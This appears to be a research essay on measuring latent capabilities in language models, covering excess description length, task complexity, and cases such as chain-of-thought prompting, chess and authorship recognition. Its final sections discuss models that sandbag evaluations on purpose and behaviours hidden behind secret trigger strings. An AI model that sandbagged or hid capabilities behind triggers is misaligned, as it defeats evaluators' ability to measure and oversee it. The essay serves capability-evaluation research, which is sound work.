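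Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") extends the idea to a whole training set. Suppose that Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it too. Both have the original model, the training procedure and the questions, but only Alice has the answers. Instead of sending billions of parameters, she can send the answers:

1. Alice encodes the first answer using the original model's probabilities and sends it.
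2. Bob decodes it with his copy of the model.
3. Both train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical.
4. They repeat this for each remaining answer, using the updated model each time.

By the end, Bob has all the answers and the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent a parameter. The total length of her messages is the prequential minimum description length,

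MDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its answer and pᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the first i − 1 examples. Further passes over the same data add nothing, since Bob already has the answers.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used this code with neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. They sent the labels in 4.1 kilobits, about 2 per cent of what a code that treats all ten digits as equally likely would need. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, related the total code length to the area under the learning curve, so a model that does well after few examples has a shorter code.

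### Excess description length

Some of those bits would remain however long the training went on, for instance because a question has two equally good answers. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren, Roger and Leike therefore subtract the bits that the trained model would still need for the same number of new examples:

EDL = MDL − n × L_test = Σ (−log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − L_test).

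Here n is the number of training examples and L_test is the final model's average loss on unseen examples. The excess description length (EDL) is the information the model absorbed from the training answers that helps it with new examples.

The first term of MDL is −log₂ p under the starting model, so EDL starts from the probability measure and adds information about how fast the loss then falls. But p is the probability of one particular answer, so the loss on a long answer also includes many bits for the choice of wording. EDL subtracts the uncertainty about wording that remains after training, but it still counts whatever the model learns about the style of the demonstrations.

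EDL subtracts the final model's loss on new examples, so memorised answers don't count towards it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the final model's loss on the training answers instead. This quantity needs no test set, and it closely tracked the gap between training and test performance on two sets of images. But a model that memorised random labels would score high on it, because the labels would take many bits to encode at first and almost none afterwards. Its EDL would be about zero, since random labels contain nothing that helps with new examples.

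### Two models with the same starting probability

Suppose two models will be trained on 1,000 questions, each with one correct answer. Before training, both models give each correct answer a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. Sampling can't distinguish the models, and making the correct answer certain takes a KL divergence of 10 bits per question for either model.

Model A's loss falls from 10 bits to 1 after a single example and stays there. Its MDL is 10 + 999, or 1,009 bits, and the trained model would need 1,000 bits for 1,000 new examples, so its EDL is 9 bits. Model B's loss falls steadily from 10 bits to 1 over all 1,000 examples. Its average loss is 5.5 bits, which gives an MDL of about 5,500 bits and an EDL of about 4,500. Both models end up giving the correct answer half the time, but model B absorbed about 500 times as much information during training.

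KL divergence doesn't capture this difference because it counts the information separately for every question. Model A needs 9 bits of information only once, because the same bits help with all the questions.

The table shows what an evaluator would measure after different numbers of examples, assuming model B's loss stays at 1 bit after the first 1,000.

| Training examples | Model A: EDL (bits) | Model A: EDL per example | Model B: EDL (bits) | Model B: EDL per example |
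|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.09 | 45 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.009 | 4,500 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.0009 | 4,500 | 0.45 |

After ten examples, model B has the lower EDL, but only because it has learned almost nothing. A low EDL is evidence of a latent capability only if the loss has also fallen a long way.

An older measure, surplus description length, avoids this problem by comparing the loss with a fixed target instead of the loss the model reached. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney et al., 2020) defines it as the area between the learning curve and that target. With a target of 1 bit, model B's surplus would already be about 90 bits after ten examples, compared with 9 for model A. But the evaluator has to choose a target that the model can reach, and may need a practically unlimited supply of examples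 to reach it. EDL needs only the losses from the first pass through the training data and a test of the final model.

### The signatures of elicitation and teaching

The last column of the table rises and then falls, while the figures for model A fall from the start. Donoway and colleagues propose using this difference to distinguish eliciting an existing capability from teaching a new one.

Their explanation for the rise is that a new skill often has many parts. Suppose that a task involves K separate concepts, each example illustrates one of them at random, and learning a concept lowers the loss on its questions by Δ bits. On average,

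EDL / n ≈ (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

This rises until n is about 1.8 times K, so with 100 concepts it peaks at around 180 examples. Early on, most new examples cover concepts the model has not seen, and what it learns from them helps with only a small share of the test. Once it has seen most of the concepts, further examples mainly repeat what it has already learned.

Elicitation needs less information because the model only has to identify which of its existing ways of answering is wanted. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example shows which. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a question. If the answer turns out to be "yes", that one word took 10 bits to send and identified the rule. Donoway and colleagues say one example can contribute at most the logarithm of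 the number of possible labels, which would be one bit here. That limit holds for the average label, but a very surprising one takes more bits.

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests these ideas on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. In many cases, a few bits in a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance.

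The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changes what a model knows in advance. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model to multiply in one notation made a later multiplication task behave like elicitation and reduced the information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100. Comparing an easy task with a hard one could not show this, because the tasks would differ in more than whether the model already had the skill. However, as with password-locked models, the researchers knew the model had the skill because they had taught it. An evaluator who sees a mixed pattern in an ordinary model does not have that knowledge to check the result against.

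### How few parameters are enough

Another approach limits how much a model can absorb by letting training change only a few of its parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) does this with randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95 per cent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve across tasks, model sizes and model families.

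At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, and in practice they probably hold less. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) estimates the capacity of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while keeping the model's original parameters fixed. An adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored about 2 bits per adapter parameter when trained on random text, though the true capacity may be higher.

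The number of parameters is still a poor substitute for the number of bits. Donoway and colleagues report that small adapters start to do much worse than full fine-tuning when EDL passes a threshold, which is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. At those thresholds, model A's 9 bits would need 90 to 900 parameters, and model B's 4,500 bits would need up to about 4,500. A 500-fold difference in information could therefore correspond to only a fivefold difference in parameters. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for the thresholds is still an open question.

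*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used an adapter that can have as few as one trainable parameter. With 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76 to 91 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83 per cent with the same number of parameters, and generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

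They suggest that the model already knew how to solve the problems and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. One of their own baselines partly supports this. In another set of experiments, they give the same model a GSM8K score of 88.2 per cent before training, taken from earlier work, so part of the 15-point gain may depend on how the test was set up. The gains on harder problems are more difficult to explain this way. Training thirteen parameters raised the score from 3.3 to 16 per cent on the 2024 AIME competition and from 30 to 54.5 per cent on the AMC competition.

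All these models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the 26 bytes do not measure how much information a base model would need. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Among Qwen models, larger ones needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. If that trend holds for dangerous skills, the update needed to bring out a given skill will shrink as models grow, but Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics.

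### A small update can be hard to find

Finding an update may take much more information than storing it. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems three times over, sampling four answers per problem each time, for a total of 90,000 answers. Each answer received a pass/fail reward worth at most one bit, so the search could have used up to 90,000 bits of feedback to set parameters that take up 208 bits. Anyone who has found such an update can share it in a text message.

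Two other papers separate the search from its result even more clearly. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an adapter learned to imitate a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. It needed only 100 problems to match that model's accuracy on two mathematics tests, for all four pairs of models tried. The adapter was 0.27 to 0.49 per cent of the size of the original model, which is at least 19 million parameters for a model with 7 billion. The count of information needed therefore depends heavily on how hard researchers try to make it small.

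Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, wanted to prove that models trained by reinforcement learning would do well on new problems. They trained a large adapter this way, taught a tiny one to imitate it and then rounded off the tiny one's parameters. The result kept 84 to 97 per cent of the performance and was on average about 14,800 times more compressible. The proof works because a very short update can't store the answers to thousands of training problems, so a high training score must mostly reflect something general. The same reasoning helps to rule out memorised answers as an explanation for a capability that appears after fine-tuning, but the update could still have taught the model a short general rule that it did not know before.

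### The length of the shortest program

Prompts, examples and adapters all supply information, but in different units. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale by treating each as part of a computer program. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define the task complexity as

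The information needed to elicit a capability from a model θ can be measured as C(T, δ | θ), the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use θ.

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use. Critics replied that performance often keeps improving with training on many more than a few examples. Part of the disagreement was about what the hypothesis meant. A new version of the hypothesis holds that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model.

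The programs in the experiments are Python scripts that either add a prompt to each question, fine-tune the model on a few training examples before answering, or load an adapter. A program's length includes the script and any text or parameters it contains, but not standard software libraries. Each script stores its text compressed using the model's own probabilities, as in prequential coding, so a passage to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

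This scale is better suited to helpful openings than sampling is, because a five-token opening that would take about 10¹⁵ samples to appear by chance takes up only about 50 bits in a program.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested base versions of three open models, which scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, just over half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2 per cent. For the smaller Olmo3-7B, a program of 3,992 bits raised a standard score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. Prompts gave the shortest useful programs, small sets of training examples did best at medium lengths, and adapters did best when length mattered least.

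The amount of information needed depends strongly on the target score. Raising Olmo3-32B from 72.2 to 78.4 per cent took a program of about 150 kilobytes, some 275 times longer than the one that reached 72.2. For the smallest model, SmolLM3, performance on GSM8K didn't level off until the program reached about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. Calling either figure "the" depth of the model's mathematical ability would be misleading.

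Post-training made the programs much shorter. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. The post-trained versions of Olmo3-7B and SmolLM3 gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits, and their best scores were higher. But both models' post-training had included the training data for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test, which may explain part of the effect. Developers also don't train models to refuse these tasks. For a dangerous task, refusal training could make the shortest program longer, while the rest of post-training makes it shorter.

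Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the measure to inform decisions about releasing model weights. They consider C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ), which is how many bits shorter the shortest program for a dangerous task is when it can use the model. If this difference is close to zero, publishing the weights doesn't make the task easier. However, nobody can estimate the first term, because that would require finding the shortest program that does the task without a pretrained model.

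### Why the counts are only upper bounds

No algorithm can compute task complexity in general. The length of any working program is an upper bound on the complexity, but a shorter program may exist. Similarly, if a skill can be brought out with a given number of parameters, fewer may be enough. A large figure may therefore mean that a capability is deeply hidden, or only that researchers have not found the right prompt, examples or adapter.

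EDL has a precise value for a given training run, but that value depends on the training procedure. Developers usually train on batches, and Alice has to send every answer in the first batch before either model improves. If model A trains on batches of 32, its first 32 answers take 10 bits each to send, and its EDL rises from 9 bits to 288. A low learning rate also increases EDL if the model takes longer to reach the same final loss. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore use the same procedure for both. So far, the definition covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, which needed the fewest parameters in the experiments by Morris and colleagues.

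Random error matters most for the small EDLs that would indicate a latent capability. If the loss varies from example to example by about 1 bit, the sum over 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 32 bits. Testing on another 1,000 examples adds a similar error, for a total of about 45 bits, five times model A's EDL. With ten training examples and 100 test examples, the error is about 3 bits. It's therefore better to look for elicitation by training on very few examples and repeating this several times with different ones.

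### Mistaking format for capability

A model can also learn the form of the answers without learning anything about the subject. Suppose a base model has no knowledge of the subject of a set of four-option questions and puts most of its probability on written-out answers, giving each of the four letters a probability of only 2⁻¹². After one example, it gives each letter a probability of one quarter. Its loss falls from 12 bits to 2 bits, and its EDL is about 10 bits. By those two figures it looks as much like a case of elicitation as model A does, but it gets only 25 per cent of the questions right.

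Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or rescaling the probabilities so that format doesn't matter. If the evaluator rescales the four letters' probabilities to sum to one, the loss in this example is 2 bits both before and after training, and EDL is zero. Teaching the format separately, for example with instructions in the prompt, has a similar effect. These methods are easier to apply to a multiple-choice test than to an exploit or a laboratory protocol, where the form of the answer and its content are hard to separate.

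### The shortage of correct answers

Estimating a success probability by sampling requires a judge that recognises success, whereas EDL requires correct answers written in advance for both training and testing. For many dangerous tasks, few people have such answers, and those who do have good reason not to share them.

Wrong answers in the training data can completely hide a capability. If the labels are unrelated to the questions, EDL is about zero however capable the model is. Training on a weaker model's answers may instead lead the stronger model to imitate the weaker one's mistakes, as happened with some of the password-locked models.

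Evaluators can sometimes make their own answers for a related task. For example, OpenAI had a model insert mistakes into published laboratory protocols, so OpenAI knew where the mistakes were. EDL on that task would measure how close the model is to finding such mistakes, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

A broad set of biology questions would be easier to assemble, but averaging over it could hide a change on the dangerous questions. If one question in 1,000 concerns a dangerous step, and training lowers the loss on those questions by 10 bits, the average loss falls by only 0.01 bits. An evaluator would have to test those questions separately, using correct answers to each, to detect the change.

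## Known cases of capabilities that were missed at first

*The Elicitation Game* notes that users and researchers have repeatedly found capabilities that ordinary testing had missed, sometimes long after a model's release. Each discovery allows a rough test of whether an estimate of p, the base model's probability of success, would have revealed the capability in advance. The evidence is often indirect because some of the models were assistants whose developers never released the base versions.

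The seven cases below fall into three groups. In two, p was appreciable under a plain prompt. In three, it was high only under a particular prompt. In the other two, it stayed near zero, although tests of the model's internal activations showed that it had the knowledge or skill.

### Visible under a plain prompt

A base model can solve far more mathematics problems if one changes only the sampling rule. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, take the probability q(y) that the base model gives to each complete answer y, raise it to a power α and rescale:

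π(y) = q(y)^α / Z.

With α = 4, the value used for reasoning tasks, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens the choice of each token regardless of what can follow it. Suppose an answer can begin with either of two words. The first has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation. The second has a probability of 0.6 and three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer that begins with it has a probability of 0.2. At a temperature of 0.25, the model begins with the first word 16 per cent of the time. Under the power distribution it does so 84 per cent of the time, because the first word leads to the most likely complete answer.

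Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. Karan and Du approximate the power distribution by repeated rewriting. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It scores both versions by their probability under the base model, raised to the power α and corrected for how likely the rewriting is to produce each version. The program keeps the new version if it scores higher, and keeps it half the time if it scores half as high. After ten rewrites, it moves on to the next block.

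The table shows the percentage of problems solved with a single answer. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Base model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
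| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, but required generating almost nine times as many tokens. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, lowering the temperature alone gave about three-quarters of the gain.

Alibaba released these models in September 2024, about a year before Karan and Du described the method. But estimating p would have revealed the skill immediately, since the base models solved half of the MATH500 problems with ordinary sampling. Even Cai and colleagues' much lower figure for Qwen2.5-7B would have been enough.

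Power sampling needs no judge, because it favours outputs that already have a high probability under the model. That makes it a poor way to look for rare behaviours. If a working exploit is 1,000 times less likely than a typical wrong answer, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the exploit a trillion times less likely than the wrong answer.

The other capability in this group is recognising an author. Piper (2026), in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, describes a private test in which she gives new models something she has written but never published and asks who wrote it. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), she announced on 17 April that Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from 125 words of a political column. A friend got the same answer on his own computer, which made it unlikely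 that the model was using her account details. The model also named her from a school progress report and from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to name her.

In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi gave the model two short messages he had written to friends, translated from Finnish, and asked it to guess the writer. It named him in 12 of 30 samples, gave his surname with the wrong first name in one, and named another Finnish writer in the other 17. On an English text about the philosophy of science, removing one sentence lowered the number of correct guesses from 6 in 12 to none.

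A model is likely to guess some names whatever the text. When Järviniemi supplied only a bland sentence about a conversation with his mother and insisted on a guess, the most common answer seemed to be the blogger Scott Alexander. A correct guess is therefore better evidence that the model recognised the writing when the writer is obscure than when the writer is famous. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) calls himself a very minor internet personality, yet the model reliably identified him from his writing. When he asked it directly for information about himself, it replied that it had none.

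The skill was probably visible before April. Järviniemi tried the previous version, Opus 4.6, six times on each of four texts. It succeeded three times on one text, once on another and never on the other two. Zero successes in six samples is compatible with a success probability p of up to 39 per cent. In the comments on *Claude doesn't know who you are*, one writer says Claude has been able to recognise him since Opus 4.5. Few people had asked Claude to identify a writer, and Piper's tests of earlier models had mostly produced flattering wrong guesses.

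That post is about the next version, Opus 4.8, which refused such requests more often and never identified the post's author when it did guess. When the commenter tried Opus 4.8, it failed on one text that Opus 4.7 had recognised but succeeded on another. Other commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model to hold back, had dropped some training that helped, or had produced a generally weaker model.

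One of them suggested giving a base model the text followed by "Posted by" and comparing the result with the assistant's answer. This test would suit the probability measure unusually well, because an evaluator could calculate the exact probability of the author's name without sampling. Dividing that by the name's probability after unrelated text would correct for how famous the author is. If the base model still gave the name a high probability, the later training had hidden the skill rather than removed it.

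### High only under the right prompt

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) began a language model's answer to each question with the words "Let's think step by step". They tested this mainly on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The model usually went straight to an answer without these words. Adding them raised the share of correct answers from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems with several steps, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on the harder GSM8K.

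The effect also appeared in Google's PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. Its score rose from 25.5 to 66.1 per cent on MultiArith and from 12.5 to 43.0 per cent on GSM8K. The original GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the discovery took about two years. However, other researchers had tried a similar sentence on a simple arithmetic problem in 2021.

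Kojima and colleagues compared 16 wordings on MultiArith. "First," worked almost as well as the best wording, at 77.3 per cent, while "Let's think" scored 57.5. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8 per cent and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5, about the same as or worse than adding nothing. The improvement therefore came from prompts that led the model to write out its working, not from the extra words themselves.

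Some of the apparent gains on other tasks came from formatting. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require some inference, the model's score rose from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent with the step-by-step sentence, but it also reached 54.3 per cent without writing out any steps when Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer with the words "The answer is".

PaLM solved a quarter of the MultiArith problems with a plain prompt, so an evaluator could have guessed that it was capable of more. There was less sign of hidden ability on other tasks. Asked to join the last letters of four words, text-davinci-002 got 0.2 per cent right without the sentence "Let's think step by step" and 57.6 per cent with it. These scores come from greedy decoding, so they are shares of questions answered correctly, not sampling probabilities. If the model wrote out its working unprompted in one sample in 100, and then succeeded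 57.6 per cent of the time, the probability p of reaching a correct answer this way would be about 0.6 per cent (−ln p ≈ 5.2 nats). A thousand samples of one question would then include about six successes. If the model wrote out its working only once in a million samples, a thousand samples would almost certainly miss the skill.

The prompt mattered even more in chess. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that ChatGPT, then known for illegal moves, could play at a rating of about 1000 if prompted correctly. Slatton (2023) nevertheless concluded that GPT-4 could not play. Even with long instructions, descriptions of the board and room to reason, it lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead. Then, on 18 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, he reported that the new model played at a rating of about 1800, the level of a strong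 club player.

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Slatton gave it the record of a chess game in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a standard format with a header naming the players and then the moves, and the model wrote the next move. In a larger test by another user, 99.7 per cent of 8,000 moves were legal.

In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave a language model a game header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players. The model imitated plausible games instead of simply trying to win. When White moved the king out on the second move, which is a joke opening, the model replied with the equally bad joke move that human players often choose. It also solved only about half as many chess puzzles when the same positions were reached through legal but absurd moves instead of the moves of the real game. Carlini suggests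 that the model may have been imitating weaker players, or that the strange moves may have disrupted its internal record of the board.

For such a model, p under a PGN prompt would have been high enough to notice in the first few games, but under a conversational prompt even a modest error rate can hide the skill. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* compares GPT-3.5-turbo, a chat model, with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model. With most prompts, the chat model made illegal moves between about 5 and 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the completion model as White and 0.25 per cent as Black. If errors are independent, only 13 per cent of games get through 40 moves without an illegal one at a 5 per cent error rate, compared with about 90 per cent at 0.25 per cent. Yet with its best prompts, the chat model's legal moves were not measurably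 worse than the completion model's.

Later work gave several explanations for the chat models' poor play:

- **Format.** A chat divides the game into messages, unlike the unbroken lists of moves in game records. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo improved its play, but versions that received the game one message at a time still made more illegal moves than versions that received it as one list.
- **Chat training.** None of the fine-tuned chat models matched the completion model, so the training that turned the model into an assistant may also have weakened its play. Commenters replied that the fine-tuning may have been too light to settle the question.
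- **Training data.** According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the pretraining data for GPT-4 included chess games in PGN, but only from players rated 1800 or higher. Willison (2024) thinks this explains why, at the time, only OpenAI's models had shown any talent for chess.

Willison also summarises experiments by the blogger Dynomight with GPT-4o, a chat model. Giving the model three example positions with valid moves helped a great deal, as did having it repeat the whole game before choosing its next move. With both changes, it played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. This was in November 2024, 14 months after Slatton's report. The result makes it unlikely that chat training had destroyed the skill. The prompt that recovered it was more elaborate than the PGN header, which suggests the skill was harder to elicit from the chat model.

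The last case in this group rests on two anecdotes about GPT-4's base model. The researcher Eric Drexler reportedly used it as a writing assistant and tried to simulate a conversation about his work, but the simulated speaker kept insisting that Drexler had written the text. In the other story, a well-known Haskell programmer gave the model two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to her drafts with her name in it. Neither account gives the prompts, the number of failed attempts or how often the result could be repeated, so nobody can calculate p from them.

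Järviniemi and others have now measured a similar skill in Claude, which makes the stories more believable. The stories also suggest why an ordinary evaluation might have missed the skill in 2023. A base model shows it most naturally when continuing a person's own writing, but most tests ask an assistant fixed questions. An evaluator could easily have measured the skill with the "Posted by" prompt, but only after suspecting that the skill existed and thinking of that prompt.

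### Near zero in samples, present inside the model

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) found facts that a model could recognise but almost never produce. They gave three instruction-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up.

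They define knowledge by ranking. For a given way of scoring answers,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer).

The external scores use only the model's token probabilities. They include the probability of writing the answer and the probability of writing "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations as it processes a question and an answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, and excluded the test facts.

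One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in three of the eight pairs. Asking the model to check each answer did so in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

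Across the three models, K was on average 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the correct answer appeared in none of the samples. The share was 7.2 per cent when the model also had to give that answer a probability below 1 per cent.

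Chance could explain some of these cases, but probably not most of them. The 9 per cent is about one in six of the questions with no correct sample, whereas a random ranking would put the right answer ahead of 20 different wrong ones about 5 per cent of the time, and ahead of 100 about 1 per cent of the time. The probe might also have picked up differences in style, because the correct answers came from a database and the wrong ones from the model.

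Sampling would not have identified these facts, because a model could fail 1,000 times whether it has learned a fact but rarely produces it or has not learned it at all. Measuring the probability of the correct answer directly would not have helped either, because it would be low in both cases.

Asking the model to check a proposed answer partly solves the problem without access to its activations. For every model and every type of question, this ranked answers better than the model's probability of writing them did. Someone with a list of candidate answers could therefore get some of this knowledge with an ordinary prompt. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so the gap took up to about two years to find. The method used to find it needs both correct answers and many labelled examples.

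Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that a model developed a capability before ordinary prompts could elicit it. They trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red objects, then asked for small blue ones, which were not in the training data. In some of the five training runs, the model learned to draw them after about 8,000 steps, and in others it never did.

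At various points in training, Park and colleagues tried two other ways to get the model to produce a small blue object. In one, they added or subtracted the part of its internal representation that corresponds to a concept such as blue. In the other, called overprompting, they exaggerated the colour value in the input. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps, but neither did before then, so they probably revealed a skill the model had already learned rather than supplying it.

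Park and colleagues also trained a model on photographs of celebrities that included no women in hats. After two million training steps, ordinary prompts still had not produced a woman in a hat. Changing the model's internal representation did produce one, and the success rate of this method rose sharply at around 500,000 steps. An evaluator who used only ordinary prompts would therefore have missed the capability for at least 1.5 million steps. However, these were small image models, and the researchers caution that most of their evidence comes from artificial data with simple, independent concepts. In the experiment with coloured objects, overprompting changed only the input, so a search over unusual prompts could have found the skill without access to the model's internals.

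### Why known cases are a biased sample

Of the seven cases, two were visible under a plain prompt, namely the mathematics that power sampling brought out and authorship recognition in Claude Opus 4.7. Step-by-step arithmetic, chess and, more tentatively, authorship recognition in GPT-4's base model depended on the prompt. The other two cases, the hidden facts and the image models, stayed near zero under ordinary prompts. Measuring p would therefore have revealed two cases readily, and three more if the evaluator had found a suitable prompt.

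These shares can't be used to estimate how many undiscovered capabilities the measure would detect. Capabilities with a high p are easier to find, so they will be overrepresented among the known cases. Suppose that models have 100 latent capabilities, 10 shallow and 90 deep, and that people discover 90 per cent of the shallow ones and 2 per cent of the deep ones. The known cases would then include nine shallow capabilities and about two deep ones. More than 80 per cent of the known cases would be shallow, compared with 10 per cent of all the capabilities.

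The time to discovery is biased in the same way, because a capability that nobody has found yet has no discovery date. Among the known cases, it ranged from less than a day for chess in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to about two years for step-by-step reasoning.

The known cases also tend to involve successes that are easy to check. Anyone can verify a sum or a legal chess move, and Piper could check the authorship answer because she had written the column herself. People whose authorship tests failed had less reason to write about them, and Järviniemi warns that the reports he had seen were incomplete and unrepresentative. Successes in biology are much harder to check, so a capability there might go unnoticed even if it appeared in samples fairly often.

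Gekhman and colleagues' results are less affected by this bias because they tested a whole set of questions instead of collecting successes. The models gave at least one correct answer to about 44 per cent of the questions, and the probe identified the correct answer in another 9 per cent. This means 1,000 samples missed about one in six of the questions where the model showed some knowledge by either test. That share applies only to short facts and those three models, and some of the correct samples may have been lucky guesses. Experiments with deliberately locked models also avoid the bias, but only for the kinds of capability somebody thought to hide.

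## When the model underperforms on purpose

In the cases above, people missed capabilities because they used an unsuitable prompt, sampling rule or test. Nothing suggests that the models were holding back. A sandbagging model is harder to measure because it deliberately underperforms when an evaluator is testing it.

The finished model's success probability, p, is a poor measure of latent capability here, because sandbagging lowers it. Suppose a model could solve 80 per cent of a set of hacking problems but deliberately solves only 5 per cent. A larger sample will only make the estimate of 5 per cent more precise. Importance sampling has the same weakness, because it estimates the same figure with less compute.

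Sampling can still catch a model that doesn't fail on purpose every time, but an evaluator can't count on such lapses. If the same model fails on purpose in 99.9 per cent of its attempts, p is 0.0008, and 1,000 attempts at a problem have a 55 per cent chance of including a success.

### A hidden trigger

p can be almost zero even when the model is fully capable of the behaviour. Suppose a model shows a behaviour every time the prompt begins with one particular string of 128 random bits, and never otherwise. Over random strings, the probability of the behaviour is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, which puts it 88.7 nats deep. Finding the string by trying a billion a second would take more than 10²¹ years on average, but anyone who knows it can trigger the behaviour by typing 32 hexadecimal characters.

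The methods for estimating small probabilities don't solve this problem, because most of them need some sign of progress towards the behaviour. If a model shows the behaviour only when it sees a 128-bit trigger, it may respond to a string with 127 correct bits just as it does to one with none. The game header that brought out GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess ability worked a little like such a trigger, but people could guess it.

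Testing the base model is useful when a later stage of training tied the dangerous behaviour to a trigger string, because the base model should still show the behaviour on ordinary prompts as often as before. This test fails if the pretraining data contained the trigger, because the base model would then also withhold the behaviour on ordinary prompts.

### The case for testing the base model

The argument for measuring p on the base model rests on three assumptions:

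- The base model has no motive to underperform.
- The capability came from pretraining.
- The base model's p reflects how capable it is.

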